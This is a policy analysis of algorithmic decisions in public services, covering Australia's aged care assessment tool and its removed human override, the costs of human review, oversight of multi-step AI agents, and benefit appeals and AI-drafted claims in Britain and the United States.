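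According to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, assessors could override the aged care tool during the trials, and the department promised in its early guidance to keep the override. The government decided to remove it before the 2024-25 budget. Lynda Henderson, who sat on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare that the group had intended it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments (*Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains*, 2026).

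The department made the change because, it told the hearing, people with similar needs received very different support under the old system, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Overall, assessors approved 20% to 25% of packages at the highest level, but in some parts of the country they approved as many as 60%. The regions' populations may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. Some people also received more than they needed, and A$4 billion in unspent funds had built up.

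### Complaints, the Ombudsman and the Senate

Between November 2025 and early June 2026, people made 989 requests for a review, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. By early June the department had finalised 606. It had changed 132 results and upheld 92, while people had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes add up to 541, and Liao does not account for the other 65. The department changed 59% of the results it either changed or upheld, which is a high share, but it covers only people who asked for a review and persisted with it.

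Some failures affected whole groups. The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, because they deteriorate much faster than most. In June the government created a separate priority route for them. An assessor who could override the tool could have helped the first such patient she met, and counting overrides by diagnosis would have revealed the pattern within weeks.

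The tool may have a wider fault, but this has not been proven. It combines 11 instruments, each with its own error rate, and those errors compound, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. No study has tested how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to need. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, though its members receive more money when classifications are higher. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the causes of older people's faster decline.

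The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in April. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported critics' objection that the investigation covered complaints and administration but not the algorithm itself. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The findings, published on 26 October, also left out the algorithm itself and did not establish how often the tool gave a wrong result.

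In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and assessments involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. The department had published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce a result from that information. Nearly a year after the launch, nobody outside the department could test the tool, and the department had not published an error rate.

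On 2 July, before the investigation had finished, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Greens, the Coalition and Pocock had sponsored the bill, and the governing Labor party opposed it. It would have let assessors overturn results that they believed understated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight over the winter. The House of Representatives later rejected the Senate's bill, Aged Care Insite reports. On 18 August the Senate backed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool, according to The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), but such motions do not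 bind the government.

The government's own changes have been narrow. Since June, assessors have been able to correct a wrong answer in a completed assessment, which used to require a formal review that could take up to 90 days. If the corrected assessment gives a different level of funding, the assessor's manager chooses between the two results. The government then added an escalation route for complex cases. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Kate Chaney complained that the escalation route, an "11th hour fix", covered only results that are "clearly incorrect".

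It is not a general override, and at the time of the Ombudsman's report assessors still had no legal authority to replace a result. The Ombudsman recommended giving them that authority for results that are clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests, but the department only "noted" the recommendation. The department expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

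The Senate's bill also had a weakness, because it let assessors raise results that were too low but not lower those that were too high. Overrides would therefore only have increased spending, and by more in offices with generous assessors. The government could limit this by letting assessors change a result in either direction, requiring a written reason and publishing each office's override rate. If one office overrode 20% of results and its neighbours 3%, someone could find out whether its assessors were too generous or its clients were different. If every office overrode the same kind of result, the department should change the rule that produced it.

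### A safeguard or an overhead?

Ilves and colleagues' question about when human review becomes an overhead follows earlier, stronger criticism of such review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 paper by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the promise of a human check makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them.

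Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both for democratic approval before launch. He did not conclude that agencies should drop reviewers and let the software decide. Under his proposal, the aged care department would have had to explain publicly why it was removing the override and show what its assessors could still catch without it.

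Whether review is worth its cost depends mostly on how many mistakes reviewers catch. If an hour of their time costs £40, reviewing all million cases costs about £3.3 million, or £222 for each of the 15,000 mistakes corrected. Reviewing only refusals costs about £37 for each of 10,000 mistakes corrected. That is much less than the £200 of staff time assumed in the earlier example for correcting a wrongly stopped payment, and it spares the family the wait. But if reviewers catch one mistake in 20 instead of half, the cost of reviewing refusals rises to £367 per mistake corrected, and the agency would do better to spend the money on fixing the software.

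An agency can find out which of these describes its own staff by sending a random half of its refusals to reviewers, letting the other half take effect without review, and having experienced assessors examine 300 cases from each half. If reviewers catch half the mistakes, about 9% of the reviewed cases should still be wrong, against 18% of the others. Samples of this size would almost certainly detect that difference. People in the unreviewed half would risk being wrongly refused, so the agency should run the test briefly and correct any mistakes in their cases at once.

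People may also reasonably want someone to consider their case before the state cuts their income, even if software is just as accurate. This is a sound argument for review, but only for review in which the official can change the outcome. The older Australian had an assessor's full attention for up to three hours, but her funding stayed the same even if the assessor disagreed with the result.

### Agents that take many steps

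Reviewing only the final decision is a poor way to check an AI agent's work, because the mistake may have happened several steps earlier. Checking each of ten steps in a million cases, at five minutes a step, would take about 520 full-time staff. An agency could let the agent stop and ask when it is unsure, but the more steps a case has, the more likely the agent is to be unsure at least once, just as it is more likely to make a mistake.

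Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, used a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment, to measure how much of the process could run without human review. Their rule sends a step to a person if the records contain too few similar examples, if past staff took many different next steps from the same point, or if a lot of money is at stake. With a fairly permissive setting, 72% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 50% of purchases could do so from start to finish. A stricter setting reduced these figures to 53% of steps and 7% of purchases. An agent advertised as "70% autonomous" may therefore leave staff with half the cases.

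They then simulated a simple agent on the most recent fifth of the purchases. With about three human interventions per purchase, 56% of purchases finished without a mistake by the agent, compared with 45% with about two.

| Human interventions per purchase | Purchases with no mistake by the agent |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 56% |
| 2.3 | 50% |
| 1.9 | 45% |

These percentages do not predict how well automation would work in a benefits office. The agent only copied the most common next step, and the test counted any departure from what staff had done as a mistake, even if it was sensible. A modern language model could do much better. However, the test also assumed that people were always right whenever a step reached them, which made the results look too good. The trade-off between checking and accuracy probably holds more widely than the figures.

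Pal and Bhattacharya's results also suggest where to place the checks. When they loosened the rule, the large increase in fully automatic purchases came from 33 situations, most of them around creating an order, recording a delivery or recording an invoice. These situations made up 13% of the decisions, but 69% of purchases passed through at least one of them. In benefit claims, the equivalent might be matching the applicant to a tax record. Having a person check doubtful matches can prevent a mistake from spreading through every later step.

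Public bodies are not organised for this kind of checking. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* describes separate oversight units and one-off approvals, based partly on interviews with six officials at six German federal, state and municipal agencies. Project teams often saw units such as data protection as opponents, and some cut back their plans before showing them to the units. Staff outside the digital units were already busy and tended to see overseeing imperfect tools as an extra burden. The sample is tiny, and all six officials had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so officials elsewhere may be even less prepared.

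*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* recommends moving much of the oversight to the departments that use the agents, while keeping some central control. Caseworkers know what a normal claim looks like, which a compliance lawyer may not. But caseworkers would be checking the tool that sets the pace of their work. They would also need screens that describe the agent's steps as parts of a benefit claim instead of showing technical logs.

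Agencies will also have to find out for themselves where their agents make mistakes. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to help assess 1,304 papers on standard tests for agents. They looked for tests that use realistic, connected tasks from public administration and also report cost and fairness. No test met all their criteria. To learn which steps its reviewers should watch, an agency will have to run the agent on its own closed cases and compare every step with what an experienced caseworker would have done.

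## Appeals after a decision

In the earlier example, reviewers who spent five minutes on each of a million claims still left 15,000 wrong decisions in place. Once the agency has sent the decision letters, it has little reason to reopen those cases, so correcting them depends mostly on the people who received the letters. Many give up before they reach a tribunal.

### From the letter to the tribunal

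Suppose software refuses a woman's claim for a disability benefit because it has misread a hospital report. The refusal letter should tell her that software took part, as several of the laws described earlier require. She can appeal without knowing this, but she may assume that an official read the report and disagreed with it, and so argue about her health instead of pointing to the misread page.

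A claimant needs reasons she can contest. If the decision letter states only that she does not meet the criteria, she has to guess what went wrong. But if it states that her hospital report recorded no difficulty with walking, she can send the page that records one.

In Britain, a claimant normally has a month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider, although it can accept a request up to a year after that deadline if she has a good reason. Once the DWP responds, she has another month to appeal to the tribunal. Americans get 60 days at each stage. Short deadlines are hardest on people who have moved or no longer check their online account, and many people in Michigan lost their chance to appeal for these reasons.

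For most British benefits, claimants must ask for a reconsideration before they can appeal. A different DWP official then looks at the decision again, and this works better when the official contacts the claimant. In 2019 the department began contacting people who had claimed the disability benefit PIP, where it thought this appropriate, to collect more evidence. The share of PIP reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January that year to 39% in December, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). In the quarter to April 2026 it was 26%.

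If the answer is still no, she can go to the social security tribunal, which is independent of the DWP. For a disability benefit, the judge usually sits with a doctor and someone with experience of disability, and the panel decides the case afresh. In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) runs disability insurance and employs the judges who hear the appeals. A further appeal goes to the agency's Appeals Council, then to a federal court. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, point out that the vast majority of cases end inside the agency.

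A new applicant who appeals has no payment to continue, so she waits without the benefit and receives arrears if she wins. Countries differ on whether they keep paying an existing award while the claimant appeals a cut. The DWP pays the lower amount, or nothing, until the claimant wins. An American whose disability benefit the SSA ends on medical grounds can ask within about ten days to keep receiving it, but may have to repay it if she loses. Scotland makes up the difference with Short-term Assistance, which people do not have to repay but must apply for. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) considers how many people apply.

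### Where people give up

The DWP made 3.6 million first decisions on PIP after an assessment between 2021 and 2025. The table scales its figures to 1,000 decisions.

| Stage | People | Awards changed |
|---|---|---|
| First decision after an assessment | 1,000 | |
| Asked for reconsideration | 200 | About 30 |
| Appealed to the tribunal | 70 | About 13 before a hearing and 30 at one |

The DWP refused about 460 of the 1,000 and gave some of the others less than they wanted, but only 200 asked it to reconsider. *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, found that only 44% of people whose reconsideration failed appealed in 2025-26, down from 52% six years earlier. Tribunals changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 65% of the cases that reached a hearing.

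The department also reviews existing awards. When claimants appealed against the result of a review, the department conceded before the hearing in 45% of cases and lost 80% of the hearings that took place. All of these claimants had already been through reconsideration. Anyone who accepted the department's decision at that stage missed the chance of a later concession.

In the United States, the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* covers people who applied between 2014 and 2023. The agency awarded benefits to 18% to 21% of applicants at the first decision. Another 2% won at reconsideration and 7% at a hearing, for a total of 29%. Nearly a third of the successful applicants had been refused at least once.

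Americans seem more likely than the British to keep appealing. SSA's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* records 605,000 completed reconsiderations and 414,000 new requests for a hearing. About 16% of reconsiderations succeed, according to Empire Justice Center, a legal aid organisation in New York, so about four in five of those refused go on to a hearing. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different people. One likely reason is that American representatives usually take their fee out of the arrears, so a claimant pays nothing unless she wins.

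Appeals take a long time. In fiscal year 2025, the SSA took an average of 226 days to make a first decision and 241 to reconsider it. Hearings took 265 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, so the three stages add up to about two years. The agency called the hearing time its lowest in two decades. Glaze and colleagues cite a count of nearly 110,000 applicants who died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision.

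### What the success rate measures

British tribunals decided 60% of benefit hearings for the claimant between April and June 2026, including 67% for PIP and 45% for Universal Credit, according to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). These rates don't show that the DWP gets most of its decisions wrong, because few people reach a hearing. In the table above, about 73 awards in 1,000, or 7%, changed at some stage, while the 65% is a share of only those who reached a hearing.

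The error rate could be higher than 7%, because 800 of the 1,000 people never challenged their decisions. If all 800 of those decisions were right, about 7% of the total were wrong. If one in ten was wrong, the total would be about 15%, and if one in four was, about 27%. Appeals cannot show which is true, so the agency still needs to check a random sample of decisions. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but someone too ill to open her post may have the strongest case. Tribunals also hear new evidence, so some successful appeals depend on facts the department never had.

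Recent figures also overstate the share of awards at the later stages until the slow cases finish, because the SSA settles awards faster than refusals. The agency therefore groups claims by the year in which people applied and follows them through every stage, according to SSA's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026), which covers its benefit for disabled people on low incomes. Building the file that tracks these claims involves about 200 steps and takes two to four months. An agency that automates decisions should link each appeal result to the original decision from the start, and record which version of the software made that decision.

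In the running example, 15,000 people still have a wrong decision after human review. If 10% of them appeal and 60% of those win, 900 decisions are corrected and 14,100 are not. The 900 is too high, because about 5,000 of the 15,000 received money they were not entitled to and have no reason to appeal. Without them, the number corrected falls to 600. The 60% may be too low for people who were wrongly refused, since the tribunals' rate also covers appeals against correct decisions. But even if all 1,500 appeals succeeded, 13,500 wrong decisions would remain.

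### One fault in thousands of cases

When a tribunal rules for the woman with the misread hospital report, the DWP has to pay her, but the software will still misread the next report with the same layout. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports that staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs blame a tool meant to speed up claim reviews for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. A veteran who appeals can get her own claim corrected while the tool continues to process other claims.

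A ruling by a higher court can lead to a change in the rule itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England heard the case of four working mothers whose employers sometimes paid them a few days early because of a weekend. The Universal Credit software then counted two months' pay in one month and none in the next, so their benefit swung up and down. The court held that it was irrational for the department to make no exception, and ministers changed the regulations so that officials could move a payment into another month. The fault had affected many other people, but correcting it took a case in one of the country's highest courts.

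Applying a ruling to past cases is a separate task. One of the tests for PIP is whether someone needs "social support" to mix with other people. In April 2016 the Upper Tribunal, whose decisions bind the DWP, interpreted this need more broadly than the department had. The department lost its final appeal at the Supreme Court in July 2019, then reviewed other people's claims. The last report on the work, *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), describes progress as of November 2025, more than nine years after the first ruling.

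British law also limits what people can get from such an exercise, because the DWP generally cannot pay other claimants for the period before the ruling. Someone it had underpaid since 2014 would get nothing for the first two years. The rules are more generous for what the law calls an official error, which the department can correct at any time without an application. A program that departs from settled law would normally count as an official error, but a mistaken reading of the law that only a later ruling exposes does not.

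Group claims can recover past losses, but they need lawyers and funding and usually take years. They also reach only those who come forward. Fewer than a third of Robodebt's victims registered for compensation in the second settlement, though some of the others may not have qualified or may have thought the sum wasn't worth the effort. By contrast, from 2020 the government used its own payment records to issue refunds, without waiting for each person to apply.

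Reopening cases in this way is the best remedy for a software fault, provided the agency keeps the inputs and the program version for each decision. Suppose 6,000 of the 14,100 uncorrected mistakes come from the same misread layout. One successful appeal followed by a search of the records would correct more than six times as many decisions as all 900 successful appeals. The agency would need a duty to search, for example whenever two appeals reveal the same cause. Otherwise it can pay the two winners and continue as before, as the Australian department did with income averaging.

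The SSA's appeals office looked for patterns in mistakes by recording why it and the federal courts sent cases back, and charting the reasons by office and court. This let staff see which policies caused the most mistakes. They found that nearly all were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right answer. The office responded with training and hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance.

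### Faster decisions, longer queues

Tribunals have little room for more cases. The British social security tribunal received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and closed 31,000. About 129,000 were waiting at the end of June, although the official count may be about 5,000 too high. The average case took 37 weeks.

Faster work at the DWP was probably part of the reason PIP appeals rose. The department cleared 91,000 PIP reconsiderations in the quarter to April, 42% more than a year before, and appeals rose by 52% over roughly the same period. Claimants can appeal only once they have the result of a reconsideration, so clearing more reconsiderations led to more appeals. The department had been clearing more than it received since October 2025, which coincided with an increase in decision-making staff, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's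 *Personal Independence Payment* page. It had also become stricter, awarding PIP to 37% of new claimants, down from 43% a year earlier.

The IFS found the same effect in asylum cases. Between 2016 and 2025, faster Home Office decisions accounted for about a third of the upward pressure on appeals, and a rise in asylum claims accounted for most of the rest.

Automation could produce a much larger surge in appeals. The Tony Blair Institute wants the DWP to clear every backlog within a year, and Large and Wain counted about 827,000 people waiting. If 7% of them appealed, the same share as among PIP claimants, the tribunal would receive about 58,000 extra cases in that year, more than its intake for April to June. Many of those cases would have reached the tribunal anyway, but over a longer period.

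More tribunal capacity would not have been very expensive. The IFS calculates that 13% more from 2021-22 to 2024-25, or about 2,500 extra sitting days a year, would have stopped the benefits backlog from growing. Stopping the immigration and asylum backlog from growing would have taken 35% more.

### Appeals written with AI

People who once gave up because they could not write a legal argument can now get a chatbot to draft one. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. Government officials made the link in 58 of them. In some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, caseloads rose 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-written claims. In almost every surge listed, people used AI to write the text and did the rest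 of the process themselves.

The collection cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, because Schmitz and colleagues included only cases in which somebody had already blamed AI. The same problem affects most of the evidence. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, received a little over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president, Adam Hatcher, called AI the principal cause and "the only reasonable inference". Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, reply that it is not yet clear where AI is responsible, or to what extent.

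The Commission has since said that its workload rose 70% over three years. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports that AI-assisted submissions take more time to resolve because they tend to be longer and more complex, and some are inaccurate. British employment judges also complained about complexity after claims rose 39% in a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*.

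Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is a harder test because it costs money to start. Claimants in England and Wales made 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) suggest checking whether judges now turn away a larger share of applications at the first stage, which might indicate that AI is adding weak cases. They also note that the rise looks less dramatic compared with the mid-2010s.

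The faster reconsiderations could explain most of the rise in PIP appeals to the British benefits tribunal, even if AI had no effect. They do not explain the 48% rise in Universal Credit appeals, and AI may well have contributed there.

More appeals can correct more mistakes. In the running example, if chatbots raised the share of wrong decisions that are appealed from 10% to 30%, appeals would correct 2,700 mistakes instead of 900. But if weak appeals also tripled and the tribunal got no more judges, everyone who appealed would wait longer, including people who had been wrongly decided against.

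### Software that checks the judges

The SSA was an early user of AI in appeals. Its Insight software checks written decisions for about 30 possible defects. It extracts the findings and reasons from the text, compares them with the agency's records and marks anything that looks wrong. For example, if a draft relies on a rule for people over a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. Appeals staff have run it since late 2017 on decisions that claimants have challenged, and hearing office staff have run it since late 2018 on drafts before the decision goes out. Insight does not decide claims or recommend remedies.

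Checking decisions with Insight is a good use of software because a missed defect leaves the claimant no worse off than before, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time. But Insight can only compare a decision with the records and the rules, so it would find little wrong if the judge wrongly disbelieved the claimant's account of her pain and still wrote a consistent decision.

The SSA's internal studies linked Insight with better and faster work, and most staff in a survey found its alerts accurate. But staff chose whether to use it in the 2017 trial, so more careful staff may have been more likely to try it. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited.

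The appeals office also used a model to predict which claims would succeed, so that staff could deal with those first. The office did not show the predictions to the people deciding the claims, to avoid influencing them. The model predicted that 10% of cases would succeed, when the usual rate was about 3%. This error moved some weaker cases up the queue, but it would have been a serious fault in a system that decided claims.

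The agency has since installed a new system for recording and transcribing its hearings, finishing by March 2025, according to its slides for a conference of claimants' representatives (SSA, 2025). Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, attributes shorter waits partly to "smarter technology" but does not identify which system helped. Shorter waits also do not show whether the decisions are more accurate.

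### Making it harder to reach a person

If AI makes challenges very easy to write, agencies will want to make submitting them harder. Ilves and colleagues raised the possibility of a longer wait or a threshold cost for people who want to deal with a human. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work and to be the quickest to introduce, but warn that they often make access to services less equal.

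In Britain, people must ask for a reconsideration of a PIP decision before they can appeal to the tribunal. The IFS estimates that the tribunal could have received about three times as many PIP appeals if everyone who asked for a reconsideration had been able to appeal directly. The extra step reduces appeals mainly because people give up. Between 30% and 40% of those who ask for a reconsideration are unsuccessful and go no further.

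Contrary to what supporters could argue, the cases that drop out may not be the weak ones. If they were, the success rate should rise as fewer people appeal. Between 2019-20 and 2025-26 the number of PIP appeals fell by 8%, but the success rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. This is only a hint, because other things changed in those years. Something similar happened in Britain's employment tribunals, which mostly hear claims against employers. Claims fell by about two thirds after the government introduced fees in 2013. When the Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017, it noted that the share of successful claims had fallen too.

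The immigration tribunal still charges a fee. Of the 17,000 appeals it closed between April and June 2026, it struck out 17% (about 2,900) because nobody had paid, up from 9% a year earlier. Those appeals ended without a ruling on whether the Home Office was right. Judges allowed 38% of the appeals they decided. If the unpaid appeals had succeeded half as often, about 550 of them would have been allowed.

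In the United States, claimants must ask the Social Security Administration (SSA) to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to a judge. This step adds an average of eight months, Empire Justice Center reports, and half the claimants who then reach a judge win. Of every 100 people who ask for a reconsideration, about 16 win at that stage. If four in five of the rest carry on, about 34 win at a hearing, eight months later than they might have. The SSA dropped the step in ten states in 1999 but had restored it in all of them by 2020. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make it optional, so that claimants could go straight to a hearing.

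The evidence therefore gives little support for charging everyone a fee or making everyone wait longer. A limit on repeated requests would be more reasonable, since a firm that files thousands of identical appeals uses capacity that others need. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity checks into the most exposed services, which would help an agency recognise such cases without charging the woman with the hospital report. Governments could also make the agency pay the tribunal for every appeal it loses. This would fund more judges when wrong refusals increased and give the agency a reason to correct its software.
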